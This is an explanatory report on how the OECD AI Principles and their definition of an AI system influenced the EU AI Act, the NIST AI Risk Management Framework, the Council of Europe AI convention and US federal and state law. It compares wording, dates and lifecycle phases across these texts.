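# The influence of the OECD AI Principles on the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the Council of Europe convention on AI

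## The OECD Recommendation, the later instruments and what counts as influence

The OECD AI Principles are ten non-binding commitments on artificial intelligence that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted on 22 May 2019. They make up the main part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Within five years, the same or similar language appeared in three other instruments: the European Union's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The evidence that this language came from the OECD is stronger for some parts of the text than for others.

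### The OECD and its Recommendation

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and the EU takes part in its work. Much of that work is research, statistics and the negotiation of common policy standards, which member governments adopt in the OECD Council. A Decision of the Council binds every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, and the OECD expects only that governments "will do their best" to carry it out. Lawyers call such public commitments by states, which no court enforces, soft law.

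The OECD mostly issues soft law. In a yearly review of its standards, the OECD (2025) counted 270 legal instruments in force, the vast majority of them non-binding. In its own assessment, the organisation's legal directorate nonetheless reports a high level of implementation, which it attributes to the evidence behind the standards, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow.

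The OECD dates its policy work on AI to a forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018, its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to work out what a set of principles should cover. More than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft, approved it in mid-March and sent it to ministers, who adopted it in May 2019. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, which were then outside the OECD, endorsed the text at the same meeting, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

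In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which had endorsed the OECD version.

The Recommendation opens with definitions. Besides "AI system", two matter for later law. The AI system lifecycle runs from planning and design through testing and deployment to operation and retirement. AI actors are those who play an active role in that lifecycle, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. The wider term "stakeholders" includes AI actors and people whom a system only affects.

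After the definitions come five values-based principles, which concern all stakeholders but put most of the work on AI actors:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values: AI actors should respect all of these, fairness and privacy among them, and build in safeguards such as human oversight
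- transparency and explainability, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can challenge its output
- robustness, security and safety, including ways to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves
- accountability, which covers traceable records and risk management at each phase of the lifecycle

The other five are recommendations to governments:

- invest in AI research and development
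- foster an inclusive "ecosystem" for AI, meaning data, computing infrastructure and ways to share knowledge
- shape a policy environment that lets systems move from research into use and that works across borders
- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market
- co-operate internationally, including on technical standards

These are the current headings, and some of them are newer than 2019. The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 the Council replaced the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. On 3 May 2024 ministers revised much of the rest. They added passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, simplified the description of the lifecycle, and moved risk management and traceability under accountability. The second principle was headed "Human-centred values and fairness" until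 2024, when ministers added the rule of law, human rights and privacy to the heading. The official text still bears the date 2019, so readers can easily compare a law from 2021 or 2023 with OECD wording that did not yet exist.

States outside the OECD can also sign up to the Recommendation, and all signatories, members or not, are called Adherents. In a report to its Council on the Recommendation's implementation, the OECD (2024) listed 46 Adherents as of December 2023: the 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When it announced the May revision, the OECD (2024) gave the number as 47, which now included the EU. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted the country among ten non-members, which makes 48 Adherents if the ten include the EU and 49 if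 they do not. The OECD's overview page still gives 47.

### Three later instruments

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, is binding law throughout the EU. It applies across economic sectors to those who put AI systems on the EU market or use them there. The European Commission and national regulators enforce it. By contrast, the OECD's principles impose no legal obligations on businesses, according to the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI regulation.

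The NIST framework is guidance for organisations that want to manage the risks of AI. NIST, a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023. The framework itself is voluntary.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Committee of Ministers adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Convention will bind the states that ratify it, along with the EU, and through them it will apply to public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf.

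For the rest of the private sector, each party can either apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will do the former and Ukraine the latter. The EU has declared that it will apply the Convention to private actors through the AI Act. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though such activities must still respect international law.

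The Council of Europe convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026, but only the EU has ratified, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed the same totals in late October, and no further ratification had been reported by early December. Some sources give higher figures for signatures. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, gave 37 for January 2025, when the register had 11, because he counted the EU's 27 members individually.

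The AI Act is therefore the only one of the four texts that imposes enforceable duties today. Borrowed wording also matters most in practice there, because a definition in a binding law determines who has to comply.

### What counts as influence

The Recommendation influenced a later instrument if that instrument would read or work differently had the Recommendation never existed. This cannot be tested directly, so any claim of influence has to rest on evidence in the texts and on what the drafters have disclosed. The definition of an AI system, the concepts of lifecycle and AI actor, and the principles each need separate evidence, because a legislature may well copy a definition to make its law fit with other countries' laws and take every duty and penalty from somewhere else.

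The best evidence of influence is a credit to the OECD for a particular passage in the later text, because the negotiators who approved the passage also approved the credit. A general acknowledgement in a preamble is much weaker evidence. The Convention's preamble, for instance, includes the line "noting relevant efforts" by other international organisations, but it does not name the OECD. Even if it did, that would show only that the drafters knew of the OECD's work.

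The next best evidence is a statement by the drafters about where their wording came from. In the Convention's explanatory report, an official commentary that helps with interpretation but is not authoritative, the Council of Europe (2024) acknowledges OECD influence of quite different degrees. The drafters took the definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 definition. For their list of lifecycle activities, they report only "drawing inspiration" from the OECD's latest work. The Recommendation as a whole is one of seven items or groups of texts that the negotiators took into account, which also include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, two G7 documents and the AI Act. Only the first acknowledgement amounts to saying that the OECD supplied the text. Drafters have little reason to credit a source they did not use, but the OECD has an interest in claiming influence, so its statements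 about its own influence need support from the drafters of the later instruments.

Without an acknowledgement, matching wording can still be evidence of influence if the OECD's version came first and the match is long, or unusual enough that two drafters would be unlikely to arrive at it independently. Adoption dates can mislead, because drafts circulate well before adoption. For example, the Recommendation and the Convention's explanatory report contain nearly the same sentence about when an operator may decide to retire an AI system. The OECD adopted its version on 3 May 2024, two weeks before the Council of Europe adopted the Convention, so either side could have copied from the other's draft. The drafters' acknowledgement, rather than the dates, points to the OECD as the source.

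Similarity of ideas is the weakest evidence of influence, because nearly every statement on AI ethics calls for transparency, accountability and respect for privacy. Such similarity may result from influence, but it can mislead in at least three ways.

Two texts may be similar because both draw on an earlier source. The OECD's expert group based the 2019 definition on the account of intelligent agents in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, so a later definition in which a system takes in information and acts on an environment may come from the textbook rather than from the OECD. The principles have even older sources, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which the preambles of both the Recommendation and the Convention cite.

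The later instruments may also have influenced the OECD. When the OECD revised its definition in 2023, it changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, partly, it said, for "alignment with other international processes". The OECD used a simplified, single-level description of the lifecycle in its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems. NIST was using such a description in January 2023, and the same simplification entered the Recommendation sixteen months later. Here too, comparing only the last two dates can mislead, because it makes NIST look like the source.

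The last difficulty is that the same governments took part in several of the negotiations. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped draft the Convention, and all except the Holy See and Uruguay were already Adherents to the OECD Recommendation. The OECD attended as an observer. The overlap was greater in the EU, where 24 of the 27 member states were Adherents by December 2023, while the AI Act was still being negotiated. This overlap makes it easy for OECD wording to enter other texts, but it also offers another explanation for any matching wording. If American officials had pressed for the same phrase at the OECD and then at the Council of Europe, it could appear in both texts without either having influenced the other.

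## The definition of an AI system in the AI Act and the Convention

Article 3(1) of the AI Act and Article 2 of the Convention define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD's 2023 definition. The Convention copies the OECD text almost entirely. Some of the AI Act's phrases also come from the OECD, but others appeared in EU drafts before the OECD adopted them. The European Commission interprets the shared wording more narrowly than the OECD does, so identical phrases may not cover the same systems.

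### The 2019 and 2023 definitions

The 2023 definition has seven elements. Inference and adaptiveness were new.

| Element | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | Convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | "machine-based system" | unchanged | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
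| Inference | none | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Environments | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 | as OECD 2023 |
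| Adaptiveness | none | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | as OECD 2023 |

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because developers do not write down every objective a system pursues. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly, and implicit if it follows from rules or training data. In explaining the changes, the OECD mentions self-driving systems that follow traffic rules without representing the rules' purpose of protecting lives. Large language models acquire their objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.

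The new verb "infers" was meant to stress the role of input. An image-recognition system in use, for example, passes the pixels of a picture through a neural network and computes a label. In March 2024 the OECD published a longer account, the explanatory memorandum (OECD (2024)), and a companion post, *What is AI?*. Both also apply "infers" to the build phase, when developers or their tools derive a model from data.

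The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI, although the OECD regards content as technically a subset of the other outputs. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real. Adaptiveness refers to systems that keep changing after release, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its user's voice. The OECD reworded the sentence on autonomy because readers could take "varying levels" to mean that a single system's autonomy rises and falls, but the AI Act still uses that phrase.

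### From the Commission's list of techniques to Article 3(1)

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group made up of statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, finds that the proposal's definition shared three elements with the OECD's 2019 definition: human-defined objectives, outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, and influence on an environment. The proposal departed from the OECD definition by referring to software and adding the annex. Critics objected to the third group in particular, because almost any computer program uses some statistics or optimisation.

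The member states adopted their position on 6 December 2022, and the Council of the EU announced it that day in the press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). They deleted the annex but kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition itself. They also added "elements of autonomy" and required that a system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. A new passage in the preamble excluded systems that only execute rules written by people.

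Parliament moved closer to the OECD definition. Several political groups and sectoral organisations had asked for that definition, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. In early March 2023 Parliament's negotiators agreed on a text that mentioned no techniques. The wording, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*, took "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD's 2019 definition. It also included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", which the OECD had not yet adopted. Parliament confirmed this text in June. It left "content" out of the article and explained in the preamble that content counts as a prediction.

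The OECD adopted its new definition on 8 November 2023, and the EU institutions reached a political agreement a month later. According to the announcement, reproduced in IEU Monitoring (2024), the compromise "aligns the definition with the approach proposed by the OECD". The agreed text, which became public in January 2024, includes the OECD's full inference clause and "adaptiveness after deployment". No EU institution's earlier position had included either, although the Council's had a shorter reference to inferring.

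Recital 12 in the Act's preamble, which explains the definition, calls for close alignment with "international organisations working on AI" but names none. The announcement is therefore better evidence of the OECD's influence, because the negotiators identify their model there. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. These would add definitions of smaller companies to Article 3 but leave the definition of an AI system unchanged.

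### Which wording came first

The dates differ from phrase to phrase:

| Wording | First official OECD definition with it | First position of an EU institution with it |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | May 2019 | Parliament, March 2023 |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | May 2019 | Parliament, March 2023 |
| "content" | November 2023 | Commission, April 2021 |
| "infers" | November 2023 | Council, December 2022 |
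| "explicit or implicit objectives" | November 2023 | Parliament, March 2023 |
| "physical or virtual environments" | November 2023 | Parliament, March 2023 |
| "adaptiveness after deployment" | November 2023 | final agreement, December 2023 |

Parliament clearly took "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD, deliberately moving towards the 2019 text. "Adaptiveness after deployment" very probably came from the OECD too, given the timing and the announcement.

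The Commission cannot have taken the word "content" from the OECD's revision, because OECD experts only began to discuss changes in November 2022. The OECD may have taken the word from the Commission, but it could also have taken it from ISO/IEC 22989, an international technical standard that listed content among the outputs of AI systems in 2022, or added it independently because ChatGPT had become popular by 2023.

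The evidence is more balanced for "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Parliament's text came eight months before the OECD's decision, but four months after the OECD's discussions began. Parliament's negotiators could have seen OECD working drafts, or the OECD's experts could have followed the leaked Parliament text. The OECD has said that it wanted its update to encourage alignment with rule-making in the EU and Japan, and that "physical" matched other international processes. These statements show that the OECD was watching the EU and make some EU influence on its wording likely, but they do not show who first proposed either phrase.

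Both bodies may also have drawn on the same outside advice. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded, distinguished explicit from implicit objectives in its 2021 comments on the Commission's proposal. Its example of a self-driving car that should reach its destination without hitting anyone is much like the one the OECD later used. Only the OECD's working drafts from the winter of 2022–23 could establish which body made the distinction first.

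The OECD seems to have taken "infers" from the EU in 2023, but the idea may have started at the OECD. Trincado Castán found no explanation for the word in the Council's documents. However, the Council's definition also refers to "machine and/or human-provided data and inputs", which resembles the phrase "machine and/or human-based inputs/data" used by the OECD's expert group in 2019. The Council's drafters therefore probably knew the expert group's text. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reprints that text, in which a system turns what it perceives into models and then interprets those models to produce options. Sun and colleagues describe the relationship as a "bidirectional feedback loop", which fits the dates better than the EU simply copying the OECD.

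### The Convention's definition

The Convention's definition clearly came from the OECD's. The Council of Europe's working draft of July 2023 defined an AI system differently, as an algorithmic system that used statistical or other mathematical methods to generate content or to assist or replace human decision-making. It did not mention objectives, inference, environments or levels of autonomy. By 18 December 2023, less than six weeks after the OECD revised its definition, the draft had one that Trincado Castán calls "identical" to the OECD's. The final treaty uses "may influence" instead of "can influence", with no obvious difference in meaning.

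According to paragraph 23 of the explanatory report, the drafters drew on the OECD definition because they valued the work of the OECD's experts and wanted common terminology, so that states could apply several AI instruments coherently within one legal system. The second reason would have favoured the OECD text even if another definition had been technically better. The states from outside the Council of Europe could also accept this text easily, since most of them were already Adherents.

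Paragraph 24 explains how to read the definition, and part of the explanation seems to come from the EU. It contrasts AI with simpler traditional software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The same phrase appears in recital 12 of the AI Act, and a close version appears in the Council of the EU's preamble of 2022. The phrase is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely. The European Commission also represented the EU in the negotiations, and the drafters list the AI Act among the texts they considered. The Convention thus combines an OECD definition with an EU interpretation, which matters because the OECD does not distinguish AI from other software in this way.

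### Five test cases

The EU negotiators said they followed the OECD to distinguish AI from simpler software. Yet the OECD writes that there is "no clear red line" between the two, and that its definition includes simple systems as well as complex ones. Recital 12 of the Act therefore adds the condition that inference must go beyond "basic data processing". In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to apply the definition. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators are likely to follow the guidelines.

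A chatbot built on a large language model is clearly an AI system under all three texts. It has learned from data, has objectives that nobody fully wrote down, and generates content.

A simple linear regression fits a straight line to past data, for example to estimate the price of a flat from its floor area. It should count as an AI system under the OECD's approach, which does not exclude simple systems, because it derives a model from data. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that linear and logistic regression can infer, but excludes them when they serve to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. It also excludes very basic predictors, such as a program that forecasts a price from the historical average. The flat-price estimate is therefore probably outside the Act, but whether a regression that scores loan applicants is also outside remains arguable under the guidelines,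 since the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Expert systems work with knowledge that people have encoded by hand. MYCIN, a medical program from 1972, used rules from doctors to reach a diagnosis from blood tests. The OECD classes this as symbolic AI, in which engineers supply the knowledge and the system reasons with it. Recital 12 seems ambiguous about expert systems, because it excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people but includes approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. The Commission includes them, giving early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI. The Convention's explanatory report contains the exclusion but not the inclusion. Its drafters took note of the OECD's memorandum, however, so a state could defend either including or excluding expert systems.

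Chess programs show the disagreement most clearly. The OECD uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a symbolic AI system, because it chose good moves by reasoning about how a game might continue. In its guidelines, the Commission describes a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions with hand-made rules. It classifies this program as a classical heuristic, which it does not count as AI. Deep Blue was essentially such a program, so the OECD and the Commission reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of machine, although both apply the verb "infers".

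A traditional weather forecast starts from measurements of temperature, pressure and wind, and solves physical equations to predict what the atmosphere will do. It fits the literal wording of the OECD definition well, because a machine takes in data and produces predictions that farmers act on. The Commission excludes physics-based simulation, even when machine learning speeds up part of the calculation, while the OECD has no equivalent exclusion.

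### Criticism of the shared definition

The weather forecast example comes from Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who criticises the 2023 definition in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for lawmakers edited by Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026). She argues that the definition includes forecasting systems that hardly anyone calls AI, and that its reliance on inference excludes Deep Blue and the early chatbot ELIZA, which people do call AI. Her reading of "infers" is similar to the Commission's in the case of Deep Blue.

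Mitchell also considers "implicit objectives" unclear to both regulators and developers. She adds that "infer" in ordinary English suggests a thinking mind, and that removing "human-defined" leaves out the people who build AI. She also objects that the definition omits training data, which people often created and whose use can affect their rights.

The OECD's memorandum addresses some of Mitchell's criticisms. It gives examples of objectives implicit in rules and in training data, and of objectives that a system learns through interaction. It also states that one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human. But lawmakers can copy the definition without these explanations, so her complaint about the text itself is still valid. Her point about training data is less persuasive, because a definition only has to identify the systems that a law covers. The law can regulate their training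 data elsewhere, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems.

The OECD's more general reply to the charge that the definition is too broad is that, in a specific context, "additional criteria may be needed to narrow or otherwise tailor the definition". That is reasonable for a non-binding text meant to suit dozens of governments. The AI Act supplies such criteria through recital 12, the guidelines and, above all, its risk categories, because most of its duties depend on what a system is used for. States that join the Convention have less freedom, since according to the explanatory report they may specify the definition further in domestic law but may not limit its scope. They can still adjust their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm, so a simple program that meets the broad definition need not face heavy duties.

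Extra criteria help less with the problem that Sun and colleagues raise, which is the unclear boundary between an AI model and an AI system. They reviewed 37 studies, selected from 896 academic records, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They conclude that most of the official definitions go back to the OECD's work, and that the boundary became less clear with each OECD revision. In 2019 the expert group described a model as a representation of the system's environment. In the 2024 memorandum, the word also referred to the component that makes inferences, any function that turns inputs into outputs, and the part of a system that chooses its actions.

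The OECD could be this vague because its memorandum expressly leaves questions of liability to governments. The AI Act needs a clearer distinction between models and systems because it gives providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems different duties. It defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" on its own. Sun and colleagues ask, for example, whether a company that modifies a chatbot has changed the model or only the system around it. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

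The OECD is only partly responsible for this gap. Its definition of an AI system does not mention models, but the OECD had no need to separate the two. The EU took its own definition from the OECD's and then made legal duties depend on the difference, with Parliament bringing duties for foundation models into the AI Act in 2023.

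## The definition, lifecycle and AI actors in the NIST framework and US law

Congress took most of its general definition of AI from the OECD's 2019 text and has kept that wording, although the OECD revised its own definition in 2023. NIST borrowed more. It adapted the definition, adopted the term "AI actor" and redrew an OECD diagram of the AI system lifecycle, crediting the OECD each time. The OECD probably also borrowed from NIST, because a phrase that NIST had stressed in its version of the lifecycle later appeared in the OECD Recommendation.

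### The 2020 statute

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger defence act, set up a programme to coordinate federal work on AI. The Act defines artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), in the opening section of the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024).

The first sentence of Congress's definition matches the first sentence of the OECD's 2019 definition for 21 words in a row, from "machine-based system" to "virtual environments". In that sentence, Congress changed only the term defined, from "AI system" to "artificial intelligence". It left out the OECD's second sentence, on varying levels of autonomy, and added one describing how AI perceives environments, abstracts what it perceives into models, and uses the models "to formulate options for information or action".

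The added sentence also comes from the OECD, though not from the Recommendation. The OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), a set of slides, includes the same three steps and dates them to 2019. The statute's phrase "machine and human-based inputs" is also close to the 2019 wording of the OECD's expert group, which used "and/or" instead of "and". Taken literally, "and" would require both kinds of input, which Congress can hardly have intended.

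Another difference, in how models are built, could matter more. Under the statute, AI abstracts its perceptions into models "in an automated manner", whereas the OECD's experts accepted that people could also build a model by hand from expert knowledge. On a strict reading, the statute therefore excludes expert systems such as MYCIN, whose rules came from doctors.

The Act does not credit the OECD, but there is little doubt about the source because the matching passage is long, both sentences have OECD parallels, and the OECD published its version 19 months earlier. The US government had helped to negotiate the text that Congress copied.

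Section 5301 of the same Act directed NIST to work with public and private organisations to write a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI within two years. Congress told NIST to "align with international standards, as appropriate", but did not name the OECD.

### What NIST took from the OECD

Congress's definition of AI originally applied to the whole division of the Act that contained NIST's instructions, but NIST wrote a different one. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs for a given set of objectives. NIST states that it adapted the definition from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and the standard ISO/IEC 22989. The word "engineered" comes from the standard, while "machine-based", "real or virtual environments" and the definition's sentence on autonomy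 come from the OECD.

NIST dropped "human-defined" from "human-defined objectives" ten months before the OECD did. The OECD's slides from February 2022 already had "a given set of objectives", so the timing does not make NIST the source of the OECD's change.

The OECD's due diligence guidance for companies gives the OECD's 2023 definition and lists the NIST framework among the texts that adopt it, refer to it or deviate from it only slightly. This overstates how close NIST's definition is to the 2023 one. NIST worked from the 2019 definition, and its version mentions neither inference nor adaptiveness.

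The framework is meant for "AI actors", a term NIST uses more broadly than the OECD definition it quotes. NIST includes advocacy groups, end users and "potentially impacted individuals and communities", whereas the OECD Recommendation classes people who are only affected by a system as "stakeholders", not AI actors. The OECD had already blurred this distinction in its 2022 slides, which list "end-users & stakeholders" in a row of actors. In practice, NIST still keeps the groups apart, as its main audience is the people who design, build, deploy, evaluate or use AI systems, and it expects the affected groups to inform them.

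### The OECD's classification framework

NIST took its picture of the lifecycle from a framework for classifying AI systems that the OECD (2022) published in February 2022. The OECD wanted to give governments a common way to describe a particular system before deciding how to regulate it. More than 60 experts agreed on the framework after a consultation that drew over 850 comments and survey responses. It has five dimensions, which the OECD illustrated with a system that scores applicants for credit:

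- People & Planet: applicants cannot opt out, and the score may affect their human rights
- Economic Context: the system works in finance, where access to services is critical
- Data & Input: it uses people's profiles and loan payments, along with rules that humans supply
- AI Model: it learns from data, and human knowledge supplements what it learns
- Task & Output: it forecasts future behaviour, and a human supervises its decisions

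In trials, respondents classified systems more reliably on the first two dimensions than on the other three, which often required technical information that developers had not published. The framework also suited specific applications better than general-purpose systems. For the text generator GPT-3, nearly every answer depended on what someone was using it for.

The OECD linked these dimensions to six phases of the lifecycle so that users could identify the AI actors responsible in each phase. System operators, for example, belong to the Economic Context dimension and are active when an organisation plans a system and when it runs one. Data collectors belong to Data & Input, and developers to the AI Model.

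### NIST's changes to the lifecycle

NIST calls its version of the OECD diagram "slightly modified". It renamed "Economic Context" to "Application Context" so that the operational setting would be more general. It also separated the people who build a model from those who verify and validate it, as a best practice. The OECD's slides had put both jobs under "developers & modellers".

NIST's main change was to give more weight to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. The OECD put both in a single phase between building and deployment, while NIST wants people with testing expertise involved throughout. With the credit-scoring system, they might question the choice of data at the design stage, test the finished model on new applicants, and check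 after release whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. NIST says regular testing lets an organisation correct problems midway and manage risks that emerge later.

The OECD's own lifecycle later moved in the same direction:

| OECD classification framework, 2022 | NIST framework, 2023 | OECD Recommendation since May 2024 | Convention's explanatory report, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| planning and design | the same | the same | the same |
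| collecting and processing data | the same | the same | the same |
| building and using the model | the same | building models or adapting existing ones | development, including building or fine-tuning models |
| verifying and validating | the same, with TEVV throughout | testing, evaluating, verifying and validating | testing, verification and validation |
| no separate phase | no separate phase | making available for use, in one phase with deployment | supply |
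| deployment | deployment and use | deployment | deployment |
| operating and monitoring | the same | the same | the same |
| no separate phase | no separate phase | retiring or decommissioning | retirement |

The OECD's 2024 text has all four parts of TEVV in NIST's order. NIST is a likely source because it had worked directly from the OECD's diagram. But US defence agencies used the term before NIST did, and American officials could have brought it to the OECD themselves. The OECD does not credit anyone for the change.

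Paragraph 15 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report lists eight activities that follow the OECD's 2024 phases in order, but it separates supply from deployment. Its reference to adapting existing models "for specific tasks" also closely parallels the OECD text. The drafters borrowed more closely from the OECD than their word "inspiration" suggests.

The lifecycle also matters more legally in the Convention than in the NIST framework, because the treaty's obligations apply to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems. The drafters wanted to cover every stage from design to retirement, "no matter which actor is involved". They left the eight activities out of the treaty because the relevant ones may change with the technology. The Convention has no equivalent of the OECD's "AI actor", since its obligations fall on states.

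The AI Act refers to the lifecycle without defining it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's lifecycle, but many of the Act's duties depend on a legal event, such as placing a system on the market. The Act gives separate duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors rather than using the term "AI actor", a division that largely follows EU product safety law. Regulators need these separate roles to know which company to fine, while NIST can write that all AI actors share responsibility.

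The Commission's 2021 proposal called organisations that use AI "users", and the final Act calls them "deployers". The new term resembles the OECD's reference to those who "deploy or operate AI", but "deploy" is too common in computing to be evidence of borrowing.

### Executive orders and the rival defence definition

President Biden repeated the statutory definition in his main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Nine days later the OECD replaced the wording on which that definition was based. To cover generative AI, Biden's order defined it separately, as models that produce synthetic content such as text and images, while the OECD added "content" to its main definition. The order also defined an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI", which would include an accounting program with one AI feature.

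President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directs the government to remove barriers to American AI. The order uses the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (Federal Register, 2025). Revoking Biden's order did not affect this definition because it is in a statute, which a president cannot revoke. Trump's later orders of 2025 on data centres, AI exports and the Genesis Mission, a research programme, do not define AI. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an online copy of the statute current through Public Law 119-102, shows no amendment to the definition.

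Federal law also has an older definition with no OECD origin. Congress adopted it in August 2018, nine months before the Recommendation, in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It consists of five alternative descriptions, and a system needs to fit only one of them:

- a system that works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data
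- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or communication
- a system designed to think or act like a human
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals

In the handbook edited by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton concludes that the drafters chose comprehensiveness over precision. The definition had to serve the military branches, defence agencies and contractors, and to support spending on a technology in which Congress feared Chinese competition. MYCIN would probably qualify under the second description, since diagnosis requires human-like reasoning, but it is doubtful that the 2020 statute covers it. Both definitions draw on Russell and Norvig's textbook, on which the OECD's experts relied. The textbook sorts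 approaches to AI by whether machines should think or act, and whether they should do so like humans or rationally.

The defence definition is still used outside the military. In April 2025 the White House (2025) announced memorandum M-25-21, in which its budget office sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. The memorandum uses the defence definition, from section 238(g), even though Executive Order 14179, in which Trump ordered the earlier rules revised, uses the other one. This is probably because the AI in Government Act of 2020, which requires such guidance, also uses the defence definition.

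### Why federal law kept the 2019 wording

Timing explains much of the difference between the US and European definitions. Congress legislated between the two OECD definitions and copied the wording into the statute instead of referring to the OECD's current definition. An OECD revision therefore does not change the US definition unless Congress amends the statute. The negotiators of the AI Act and the Convention were still working on their texts in November 2023, so they could adopt the new OECD wording.

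Congress has also had less reason than the EU to update its definition of AI. The 2020 statute mainly organises research, advice and standards work, so a slightly outdated definition affects few companies, whereas the definition in the AI Act helps determine who faces fines.

State legislatures, which do regulate companies, have moved to the OECD's 2023 wording. Colorado's AI Act of May 2024, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, for "any explicit or implicit objective". The definition includes "content" and "physical or virtual environments" but omits autonomy and adaptiveness. Cavello and colleagues trace the definition to the OECD's revision, and its wording supports that attribution.

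The Colorado law's duties on companies were due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026. In December 2025 Trump singled out the law in Executive Order 14365, arguing it might force AI models to produce false results. The order, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. None of this opposition concerned the law's definition, which remains good evidence of the OECD's influence whatever happens to the duties.

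California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, combines NIST's phrase "engineered or machine-based system" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and the verb "infer" from the OECD's 2023 definition.

### The revision of the NIST framework

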